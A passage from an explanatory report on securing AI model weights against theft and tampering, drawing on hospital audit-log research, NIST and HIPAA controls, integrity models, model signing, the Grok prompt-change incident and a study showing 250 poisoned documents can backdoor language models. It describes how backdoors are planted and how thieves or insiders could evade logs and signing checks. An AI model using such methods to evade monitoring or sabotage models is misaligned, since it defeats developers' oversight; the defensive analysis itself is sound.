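| Outcome | Allowed | Allowed, 2 terabytes written |
| Identities | The doctor and the patient | The service identity, the engineer who started the job, both approvers and the checkpoint |

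For model weights, investigators most need to know where the data went and how much left. NIST's discussion of AU-3 mentions destination addresses but not the amount of data, so developers have to add a field for it. Hospitals can often omit this field because the log entry already identifies the patient whose privacy is at stake.

### What NIST and HIPAA require

Most controls in NIST's audit family concern what an organisation does with its log entries. The organisation chooses which events to log and explains why they would be enough to investigate an incident (AU-2). It reviews the entries at an interval it sets (AU-6), protects them from alteration (AU-9) and decides what to do if logging fails (AU-5).

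NIST accepts that logging every access to every file may slow a system down too much, so an organisation can keep the ability to log this way and switch it on only in particular circumstances. This makes sense for an office network with millions of files, but a developer has far fewer checkpoints and can log every time a program opens one without slowing the system too much.

HIPAA's audit duty is a single sentence in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, which requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. The same section requires a unique name or number for each user, which a hospital needs to trace a log entry to a person. TRICARE's *Audit Controls* (2003), a guide from the US military's health programme, distinguishes the duty to install logging from the duty to review the records. A hospital can buy software to do the logging,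 but reviewing the records takes staff time for as long as the system runs.

Section 164.312 last changed in 2013. The department proposed a stricter security rule in January 2025, but the rule is no longer on its regulatory agenda and will not become final before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software.

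Federal certification requirements for health-record software are more detailed. Under *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), software must record whether its audit log is on or off, unless no user can turn it off. *Auditable events and tamper resistance* adds that the entries must include changes to users' privileges and let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart. These requirements may not last. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the criterion for removal. However, Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) significantly scaled back its plans before finalising the rule. An AI developer would still do well to copy these requirements, because an administrator who turned off the log for an hour would then leave evidence of it.

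### Four purposes

An organisation may keep a log for any of four purposes, and a log that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

- Deterring staff requires them to know about the log and to believe that someone looks at it.
- Detecting misuse requires a way to find the few improper entries among the proper ones, soon enough to do something about them.
- Reconstructing events requires complete entries that nobody has altered, but investigators can take months over it.
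- Proving compliance requires evidence that an outsider can check.

Compliance is the easiest of these to demonstrate and the least informative about theft. In *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to examine access logs or replacement policies for encryption keys and passwords, check that developers sign their weights and checkpoints, and confirm that staff review API logs regularly. A developer whose staff review the logs monthly could reasonably claim to do so regularly, but might still take four weeks to notice a stolen model.

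### Warning hospital staff by email

The clearest evidence on deterrence comes from a trial at a large academic medical centre, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *JAMA Network Open*). Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff for opening patients' records without cause. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed them on the night of the access to say that they had opened a record with no known work-related purpose, and that doing so without authority violated privacy. The other 225 received no email.

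By the end of July, 4 of the warned staff (2 percent) had opened a record improperly again, compared with 90 of the unwarned staff (40 percent). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warning worked without immediate punishment, although many recipients probably expected to be punished.

The monitoring system was recording both groups. Two-fifths of the unwarned staff still carried on, so the log itself did little to discourage them. Learning that someone had noticed seems to be what changed people's behaviour.

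The trial has some weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomised, although they say the centre selected the warned staff at random. It took place at one institution. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The results include only what the monitoring system caught, so a nurse who responded to the email by asking a colleague to look up the patient would have counted as a success.

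Unwarned staff committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as the person's first violation. The centre forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without written permission, and many of the offenders may have been following the case of someone they knew. Such people can stop without giving up much.

### Explaining millions of accesses

A hospital has to find an improper access before it can warn anyone. In one week, the CareWeb records system logged about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Fabbri and LeFevre reasoned that a legitimate access usually has a reason that the hospital has recorded elsewhere. Their program looks for a path through the database from the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects them and explains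 why he opened her file. The general form of such a path, called a template, can explain many accesses.

Four simple templates explained 90 percent of the log. They covered users who had an appointment with the patient, had seen the patient on a visit, had written a document about the patient, or had opened the same record before. The last template accounted for most of that 90 percent. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at each user's first access to each record, the other three templates explained about 11 percent. Appointments usually list a doctor but not the nurses, pharmacists and radiologists who also need the file.

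To fill this gap, they used the log itself to work out who works with whom. If *n* people opened a patient's record, each pair of them had 1/*n*² added to their connection score. Two people who shared a patient with one other colleague therefore gained far more than two who shared a patient with fifty. A clustering program then divided the staff into groups with high scores, which included recognisable teams from the cancer centre and psychiatric services. The method counted a nurse's access as explained if the patient had an appointment with someone in the nurse's group. Using groups learned from the first six days, it explained over 94 percent of accesses on the seventh.

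The remaining six percent of 4.5 million weekly accesses is still 270,000 to review. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013) improved on this in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* by adding patients' diagnoses as a source of reasons. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a research workshop summary, claims that the approach filters out 95 to 99 percent of accesses. At Michigan's volume, even 99 percent would leave 45,000 a week, so the program also ranks accesses by how suspicious they look.

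The template for repeat accesses treats an earlier access as a reason for the next. In the email trial, 96 percent of the unwarned group's further violations involved a patient whose record the same person had already opened improperly. A program using the template would have excused nearly all of these violations, so reviewers would have had to catch the offender the first time.

### What the hospital studies leave out

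Neither study tested a thief who expected the log and planned around it. Jiang and colleagues measured whether people offended a second time, but someone who copies a complete checkpoint doesn't need to. Fabbri and LeFevre tested their templates against fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. These are easy to tell from real accesses because random pairs rarely have an appointment in common. A thief using a cancer nurse's account could open only the files of that nurse's patients, so that every access had an explanation.

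When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records without narrowing the staff groups, about a third of the accesses that the method explained were fakes, even though the fakes were random. Templates broad enough to cover everyone who legitimately helps with a patient also cover some people with no role in that patient's care.

Fabbri and LeFevre explain that hospitals rely heavily on logs because precise access rules are hard to maintain when medical students can change departments every week, and because a wrong refusal can harm a patient. Hospitals therefore give many more people access to each record than need it, and try to catch misuse afterwards. An AI developer has less reason to grant such broad access, because most of its staff can do their jobs without reading the weights. It can restrict access first and use the log to watch the few people and programs that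 still have it.

### Which events to log for weights

A log of reads is useful to a hospital but reveals very little to a developer about a model in service. If the service runs on 116 servers and each restarts once a day, the storage system records 116 complete reads of the weights every day, all legitimate and all by the same service identity. The accelerators then read the weights from memory far too often for anyone to log those reads. A malicious program that copied the weights from memory would add nothing to the storage log.

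The useful events are rare ones that a thief would find hard to avoid.

| Event | Ordinary cause | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave sends data to a new destination | The developer has added a storage server | No record of a new server exists |
| A program runs beside the weights for the first time | A software update | The update was not on any team's schedule |
| Data leave the enclave | A backup, or a new data centre | The size is close to a checkpoint's, or many small exports add up to one |
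| The key system lets a machine decrypt the weights | A server has restarted | There are more key releases than restarts |
| Someone's permissions change | A new job or project | The permission lasts a few minutes and then disappears |
| Logging stops | A fault or maintenance | It stops just before one of the other events |

Comparing two logs often reveals more than reading either alone. For example, if one log shows 117 key releases and another shows 116 restarts on the same day, one machine decrypted the weights for some reason other than a restart.

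Fabbri and LeFevre's method should suit these events better than it suits hospital records. Every export should have a cause that the developer has recorded, such as an approved request or a purchase order for new equipment. A program can search for that record as theirs searches for an appointment. If the enclave produces a few hundred such events a week instead of several million, security staff can investigate every one that has no explanation. The method fails if an intruder controls the accounts that file and approve requests, because the intruder can then create a record that explains the theft.

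### Finding the person behind a program

An investigator can't tell whom to question from a log entry that names only "inference service". NIST's control on non-repudiation (AU-10) calls for evidence strong enough that an individual can't plausibly deny an action, including one taken by a process on their behalf.

For a service identity, that evidence is usually spread over several systems. The storage log records which program read the weights, the job scheduler records which engineer started it, and the code-signing system records which reviewers approved that version. These entries need a shared job number so that an investigator can match them. If engineers can start jobs from a shared account, the investigator can trace a job only to the account, not to the engineer. The developer should also log administrators' commands in full, because the name of a copying command doesn't show where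 the copy went.

AI agents need the same treatment. When an employee asks an agent to fix a fault and the agent starts two others to help, every log entry should identify both the agent that acted and the employee who set the task. Otherwise an employee may take the blame for something an agent did unasked, or use an agent as an excuse for their own actions.

Even a complete audit trail identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. NIST suggests comparing computer logs with records of physical access. If an engineer's account approved an export from a data-centre terminal, but the engineer's badge had last opened a door in another city, investigators should suspect a stolen credential before they suspect the engineer.

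### The time available to respond

If a thief sends data out at *r* bits per second and the defenders cut the connection *d* seconds after the transfer began, the thief has *rd*/8 bytes. If each record occupies *b* bytes, the organisation has lost *rd*/(8*b*) records, up to the size of the database. Until the whole database has been copied, stopping the transfer an hour earlier protects more patients, so even a slow response is worth making.

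For weights there is a threshold. Let *S* be the size of the file in bytes and *f* the smallest fraction of it that would be useful to a thief. The defenders prevent the harm only if

*d* < 8*fS*/*r*.

Stopping the transfer as late as an hour before that deadline still saves the model, but doing so an hour after it achieves very little. The table is based on a 1 Mbit/s connection, 10-kilobyte records and a 2-terabyte model. The last column uses RAND's effective size, which is a tenth of the file size.

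| Response delay | Data gone | Records lost, out of a million | Share of the weights | Share of the effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 225 MB | 22,500 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 3 days | 32 GB | All | 1.6% | 16% |
| 30 days | 324 GB | All | 16% | All |

A three-day delay is realistic if an alert is raised on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday. With that delay, a hospital would have lost the whole set of records on the first day, while the developer would have lost under 2 percent of its weights file by Monday. That fragment may well be worthless to the thief.

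Such a delay is tolerable because the connection is slow, though an outbound limit only postpones the theft if nobody is watching the log. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a published 30-minute delay in monitoring AI agents is short enough, given how quickly agents act. With the same delay, an export at 10 Gbit/s would remove the whole model before the alarm sounded.

NIST's audit log review control lets each organisation choose the interval between reviews and sets no maximum. A company that chose twelve months would satisfy the requirement to set an interval, but a thief copying at 1 Mbit/s could take the full weights file in about half that time.

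When a response must follow detection quickly, people are too slow and the response must be automatic. The enclave's boundary can hold any unapproved export until someone has checked it. A mistaken block delays some engineers by an afternoon, whereas a hospital that blocked doctors in the same way would soon need emergency overrides, which many hospitals already have.

A thief may also copy a finished model in instalments. Seven leaks of three days each would together exceed the effective size in the table, though each looks minor on its own. Defenders therefore need a running total of all the data that has left since they created that version of the model, and have to keep the log for longer than the slowest theft they want to catch. At 100 kbit/s, for example, copying the effective size of the model would take 185 days.

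### Protecting the log from administrators

An intruder with an administrator's powers can delete the entries that record the intrusion. NIST notes that people with privileged access who are the subject of an audit may interfere with its records. It recommends limiting control of logging to a small subset of privileged users, and lists read-only access and a two-person rule for deletion as further options. The log should also be stored on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who breaks into the monitored machine doesn't also gain access to its log. The people who manage the logs don't need to read the weights.

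Cryptography can make alterations visible. The logging program computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the entry and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is practically impossible to reproduce from a different text. Someone who changes entry 500 also changes fingerprint 500 and every later one.

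An administrator who controlled the whole log could change an entry and then recompute all the fingerprints. The system therefore regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a machine that the administrator can't alter. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the copies on that machine. If the system sends one every minute, the administrator can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without detection.

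These fingerprints reveal tampering but can't restore what the tamperer removed. To preserve the original entries, NIST suggests write-once storage hardware. It adds that this hardware doesn't protect records before they reach it, so an intruder who controls the server can still make it write false entries or none at all. A developer can address this by recording the same events on separate equipment. For example, if a device at the enclave's boundary counts 30 gigabytes leaving and the server's log accounts for only 2, the server's log is wrong.

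Audit logs create a problem for weight enclaves that hospitals don't have, because a log sent outside is data leaving the enclave. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow out at most 800 entries of 500 bytes each hour, even if nothing else left. A compromised program could also hide pieces of the weights in its log entries. It is safer to keep the full log on write-once storage inside the enclave and send out only alarms and fingerprints of the log. At 32 bytes a minute, the fingerprints take up less than 2 kilobytes an hour.

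The developer must also decide in advance what happens when logging fails. The options NIST lists include overwriting the oldest entries, stopping recording, and shutting the system down. Overwriting is dangerous because an intruder can generate thousands of trivial events to push out the important ones. Shutting down isn't always practical, since a hospital, for example, can't turn off its records system just because a disk is full. A developer can take a middle course by continuing to answer customers but suspending exports, new code and permission changes until logging works again.

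### Employees and foreign states

A simple model of deterrence compares what a person expects to gain from an offence, *g*, with what they would lose if caught, *c*, multiplied by the probability of being caught, *p*. If *pc* is greater than *g*, the offence isn't worth it. In the email trial, the staff who received a warning had just learned that *p* was much higher than they had thought. They could also lose their careers, and *g* was mostly the satisfaction of curiosity.

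Most employees of an AI developer are in a similar position when it comes to minor misuse, such as opening a colleague's restricted project. A quick message from the security team takes little effort and is probably effective in these cases. Theft of a frontier model is different because *g* can be enormous. An employee who means to sell the weights and leave the country expects to be gone before anyone reads the log, which reduces both *p* and *c*.

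The threat of punishment barely deters a foreign intelligence service. Its officers work from abroad, and their own government won't hand them over for trial, so *c* remains small even if the developer is certain to find out. The service can also change the incentives of an employee it recruits by paying more, promising refuge or threatening the employee's family. An indictment may deter the next recruit, but it doesn't recover weights that have already been stolen.

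States have reasons to avoid discovery, because a detected operation can expose their methods and deprive them of a well-placed employee. A state that wants to stay hidden may copy the weights slowly, in amounts that resemble ordinary traffic, which gives a developer that tracks the total data transferred more time to notice. An alarm that comes too late to stop the theft can still help. If the stolen model has strong hacking abilities, the developer can warn likely victims and help them repair their software before the state uses the model.

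Deterrence doesn't obviously apply to AI agents, which have no job or liberty to lose. A developer can revoke an agent's permissions after a suspicious log entry, but this prevents the agent's next action rather than deterring it. For agents, as for foreign states, a developer should judge its logs by how quickly they lead to a response.

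## Changing weights and training data without permission

Someone can sabotage a model without copying it by changing its weights or training data and letting the developer deliver the altered model to customers. Limits on outbound data transfers don't stop this, because no large file has to leave the network.

### How integrity differs from secrecy

In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba described a system as having integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour. The code doesn't have to be good. A model that flatters its users has integrity in this sense if its developer wanted the flattery and nobody has tampered with the model since.

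Biba gave secrecy and integrity separate labels because a file can be open for anyone to read even though hardly anyone should change it. FIPS 199 later scored the two separately as well.

Theft and tampering also differ in what an attacker needs. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, points out that a program must read a secret to leak it but can corrupt a file without reading anything. Removing raw read access, though effective against theft, therefore does little to prevent tampering. For example, a training engineer who can't read any weights may still be able to start a job that changes all of them.

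Biba also distinguished direct sabotage, which he compared to attacking someone with a knife, from indirect sabotage, which he compared to poisoning their food. Overwriting a checkpoint is direct sabotage, while planting documents in the training data is indirect because the developer's own training program then damages the model.

### Biba's rules

Biba proposed several policies, and the strictest is now usually called the Biba model. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, states it as two rules, where *i*(*s*) is the integrity level of a program and *i*(*o*) is that of a file:

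- *s* can read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*).
- *s* can write to *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Biba's rules stop unreliable data from flowing up into trusted files, the reverse of Bell and LaPadula's rules, which stop secrets from flowing down into public files.

A strict integrity policy would forbid the way developers train language models. The training program writes the weights, which need a high integrity level, so the program needs a high level too. But then it can't read web pages, which have a low level because almost anyone can write them.

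Two of Biba's other policies allow training, but each has a drawback. Under the low-water mark policy, a program can read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. After reading one web page, a training program could write only to files ranked no higher than that page, so the weights would have to rank that low too. Under the ring policy, a program keeps its level whatever it reads and has to check its inputs itself. Developers in effect train under the ring policy. Biba acknowledges in his MITRE report that this policy gives weaker assurance against indirect sabotage, because the protection depends entirely on how well the program checks its inputs.

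The report also describes a version of the low-water mark that keeps a record without blocking anything. Each file has a "corruption level", the lowest integrity level of any information that could have influenced it. A developer could keep such a record for every checkpoint, though it would be more useful if it listed the sources as well as their level.

### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

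Banks care at least as much about keeping balances correct as about keeping them secret. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had focused on secrecy to meet military needs and neglected the integrity that businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their alternative as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

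A well-formed transaction is a change that people can make only through an approved procedure. A bank clerk can't type a new balance into an account. The clerk runs a transfer procedure, which takes £100 from one account, adds it to another and logs both steps. The model requires several other things:

- A list states who may run which procedure on which data.
- The person who certifies a procedure can't also run it.
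- Every procedure logs enough to reconstruct the change.
- A procedure that takes in outside data must either turn them into valid data or reject them.
- A separate check confirms that the stored data are valid to begin with.

Much of this suits model weights well. A training service can be the approved procedure, and engineers can submit jobs to it without write access to the checkpoint files. The last item is harder to apply because no known equation distinguishes sound weights from sabotaged ones. A bank, by contrast, can check its books by confirming that yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals today's balance.

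### A corrected record and a fine-tuned model

Suppose a pharmacist cuts a patient's daily dose of a drug from 5 milligrams to 3, and an engineer fine-tunes a model with a trillion weights.

| | The corrected dose | The fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | One number | Up to a trillion numbers |
| What the log can show | The old dose, the new dose, the pharmacist and the reason | The old file, the new file, the engineer and the training job |
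| What a reviewer can compare it with | The prescription or a blood test | Nothing, for any individual weight |
| Time to read the change | Seconds | About 32,000 years at one weight a second |
| How to undo it | Restore the old dose | Load the old checkpoint |

However fast they read, reviewers can't tell whether changing a weight from 0.0132 to 0.0129 is right, because nothing specifies what the number should be. A program can measure how far each layer has moved, which might reveal that an engineer trained parts of the model that the request didn't mention, but these measurements don't show whether the model has learned to be polite or to leave a security hole in the code it writes.

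Undoing the change is as easy for the model as for the dose, provided somebody knows that it needs undoing.

### Hashing and signing a model

A developer can at least make sure that nobody has swapped or edited a finished file. It can sign the model, as it signs the programs in a weight enclave. Signing uses hashes (the fingerprints that also protect audit logs) and a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who will check the model.

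1. A program computes a hash of each file in the model, including the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. A signing program uses the private key to compute a signature for the manifest.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, whoever holds the private key signed exactly this manifest.
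5. The recipient computes the hashes again from the files on disk and compares them with the list. If anyone has changed one bit of one weight, that file's hash no longer matches.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for the whole model, because separate signatures would let the files get out of sync. For very large files, it suggests hashing portions in parallel. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second per machine, hashing 2 terabytes takes about 17 minutes on one machine and 10 seconds on a hundred.

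Model-signing tools are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signatures. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

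Checking the signatures on models has lagged behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement is still manual when servers download a model to run it. A RAND list of controls for model weights calls for regular checks with hashes, checksums and signatures, including after the first delivery.

Someone who steals the private key can sign a tampered model, and it will pass every check. One defence is to use certificates that expire soon after signing. Another, described in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, is a public log that nobody can edit, where developers can look for signatures they didn't make. A developer with an unannounced model may not want its signatures in a public log, but the OMS format also works with a private one.

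### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature can reveal only changes made to a file after it was signed. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It therefore recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at publication. If the hashes differ, someone has to explain why the model changed between the two signings.

Sometimes a changed hash has an innocent explanation. A compressed copy of a model, for instance, has a different hash from the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap between signed models and the compressed versions that servers load. The developer has to sign each compressed version, and needs evidence that the converter did nothing besides compress the model. A fine-tuned model also needs new hashes and a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification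 for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

A server may keep using the copy of the weights in its memory for weeks after checking the signed file. An intruder who can write to the accelerator's memory can change the model without changing that file, so servers need to reload or recheck their weights periodically.

The most serious limit of signing models, as with signing code, is that the developer may unknowingly sign something harmful. CoSAI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key, but it is a better example of this problem. Intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building an update, and the company then signed the update with a genuine signature and sent it to thousands of customers. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

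### Reviewing the process instead of the numbers

Training can be written as a function:

*W*₁ = *T*(*W*₀, *D*, *h*),

where *W*₀ is the starting weights, *D* the training data, *h* the settings, *T* the training code and *W*₁ the new weights. A reviewer can't judge *W*₁ by reading it. What remains is to inspect the data and the code, confirm that the approved procedure really used them, and test how the new model behaves.

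| Reviewed | Main question | What the review can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who supplied each example, and what would it teach? | A few bad documents among millions |
| Code | Does the program do only what the request describes? | A flaw hidden in an outside library |
| Procedure | Did the approved code start from the approved weights and use the approved data and settings? | Approved inputs that were already harmful |
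| Behaviour | What does the new version do that the old one didn't? | Anything that appears only after a secret trigger |

A saboteur can install a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Tests of the model's behaviour can easily miss it. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Reviewers have a much better chance of finding the trigger in the training data, where the saboteur had to include it.

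Behavioural tests are still necessary because data that look harmless, even to a reviewer who reads every example, can have unwelcome effects. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign examples could weaken a model's safeguards.

A developer can document the procedure by signing what CoSAI calls a provenance claim, which states that a named process produced the model from named inputs. The claim is only as reliable as whoever signs it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that there is still no efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Inside a weight enclave, the training service can hash the data as it reads them and then sign the claim itself, so nobody has to rely on an engineer's statement.

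A reviewer can also rerun part of the training. For example, the reviewer can start from the checkpoint at step 10,000, train on the logged data for the next hundred steps, and compare the result with the checkpoint saved at step 10,100. The two may not match exactly, because parallel chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The comparison therefore needs some tolerance, and a patient attacker could try to keep each change within it.

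Clark and Wilson's separation of duties then determines who does what. Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a model on 10,000 customer-service conversations. One person assembles the data, and someone outside the team reads a sample. The training service runs the job, and evaluators compare the old and new versions, including on subjects unrelated to customer service. Two people approve the release, as they would any other sensitive operation on weights. This may take days, which is hard to justify for an experiment that will never leave the lab, so the full review can wait until someone proposes to deploy the result or train another model from it.

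In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, should resist changes by one person acting alone. He also doubts that companies will invest enough in this without outside pressure. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

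Review procedures fail if people can bypass them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

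A prompt here means the written instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. The incident was much easier to deal with because it didn't involve Grok's weights. Anyone who opened the prompt could read the new instruction and delete it. Users had also noticed the strange answers quickly. If the same person had fine-tuned the model to respond to a rare trigger, there would have been no written instruction to find, and users might not have noticed anything.

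xAI therefore had a change that was easy to review and a process for reviewing it, but the system let someone skip the process. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company promised further checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. It had reason to act sooner. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

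xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review them. This helps only if the published prompt is the one that Grok uses. A developer could show auditors that they match by having the server log a hash of the prompt it loads. No similar publication would help with weights, since outsiders couldn't read a trillion numbers any better than employees can.

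### How few poisoned documents it takes

Anyone who can put a page on the web can add to a language model's training data. Developers used to have some reason to think that this was tolerable. In earlier experiments on poisoning, or planting harmful examples in training data, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and larger models would require even more.

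Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also tried some other amounts of clean text and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

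Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked reliably at every model size tested.

| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 250 | 0.0035% | Worked |
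| 13 billion weights | 250 | 0.00016% | Worked |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents and has more places to insert them in the larger training sets.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

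The experiments show that a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection, but they don't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a frontier model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would cause little harm. More complex behaviour may need more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

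The finding also undermines a standard practice in data governance, which is to audit a large collection by reading a random sample. If 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, the chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a sample of *n* is about

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ.

A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents of web text has a 1 percent chance of coming across a poisoned one. An even chance would require reading about 720,000, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document on sight. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for sampling to work. If 250 of 10,000 examples are bad, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them 92 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to have people read fine-tuning data and to rely on software for web text.

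A developer can apply ordinary write controls once the data are inside its network. It can hash each dataset on arrival, let only approved programs change the data, and log who added or removed which documents. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The log should therefore also identify the contractor who supplied each example. These controls protect the data from later tampering, but they will not detect a document that was poisoned before it arrived.

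### Screening outside data

Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. The rule covers everything a model might take in, including training text, test questions, code, images and audio. Software screens each item for poisoning and other hostile content. Items that pass can move inside. Suspicious or ambiguous ones are quarantined, and people review either all of them or a sample large enough to test the software. Training data and code for critical systems must meet stricter thresholds than other material.

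In Clark and Wilson's terms, the screening software is the procedure that turns outside data into valid data or rejects them. The staging area ensures that all outside data go through this procedure, but the software can still misjudge them. Thiergart and colleagues call the detection of hostile content an open research problem and the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require developers to invest in better detection, but say it is uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

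Human review fills only part of the gap, because the rule sends people just the items that the software has flagged or failed to process. A poisoned document that fools the software never reaches them. Reviewers could also read some of the items that passed, but for web text this would be no more likely to catch a poisoned document than any other random sample. Workload also limits review. If the software flagged one in a thousand of 260 million documents, one person spending a minute on each of the 260,000 flagged would need more than two years of full-time work.

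Screening should still stop crude attacks, because a program can easily spot several hundred random tokens in a row, like those in the experiment. But a skilled attacker would write fluent text with a trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase.

Detectors may improve after a model has finished training, so Thiergart and colleagues have developers record which version of the software screened which data, so that old data can be screened again. If the new software finds poisoned documents, the developer needs to know which models were trained on them, and when. Every checkpoint from that point on is suspect, as is every model fine-tuned from one of those checkpoints. More training on clean data might remove the backdoor, but nobody could be sure that it had. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the first poisoned document, if the developer has kept one.

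## Retention and deletion of checkpoints, backups and training data

Keeping checkpoints allows a developer to return to a clean one, but any checkpoint it keeps can be stolen. A retention schedule sets in advance how long to keep each kind of data, which event starts that period, and what staff should do when it ends.

### Retention schedules and legal holds

Laws on records set minimum retention periods, maximum periods or both. HIPAA's security rule requires a hospital to keep its written security policies, and records of the actions the rule requires it to document, for six years from their creation or from when they were last in effect, whichever is later. This minimum doesn't apply to medical charts, whose retention US states mostly regulate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a maximum through its storage-limitation principle, which lets an organisation keep data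 in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, with exceptions for public archives, research and statistics. The regulation gives no number of years, so each organisation has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a retention period for checkpoints. HIPAA's retention period applies to documentation, and the GDPR applies to weights only if they contain personal data, for instance because the model has memorised it.

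Once an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, a legal hold suspends its deletion schedule for anything that might be evidence. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case between the *New York Times* and OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September.

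The same lawsuit could require a developer to keep a model and later destroy it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Those models may be evidence until the court decides. A legal hold only requires a developer to preserve the model file, so the developer can take a disputed model out of service and store it offline.

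### What erasure assumes

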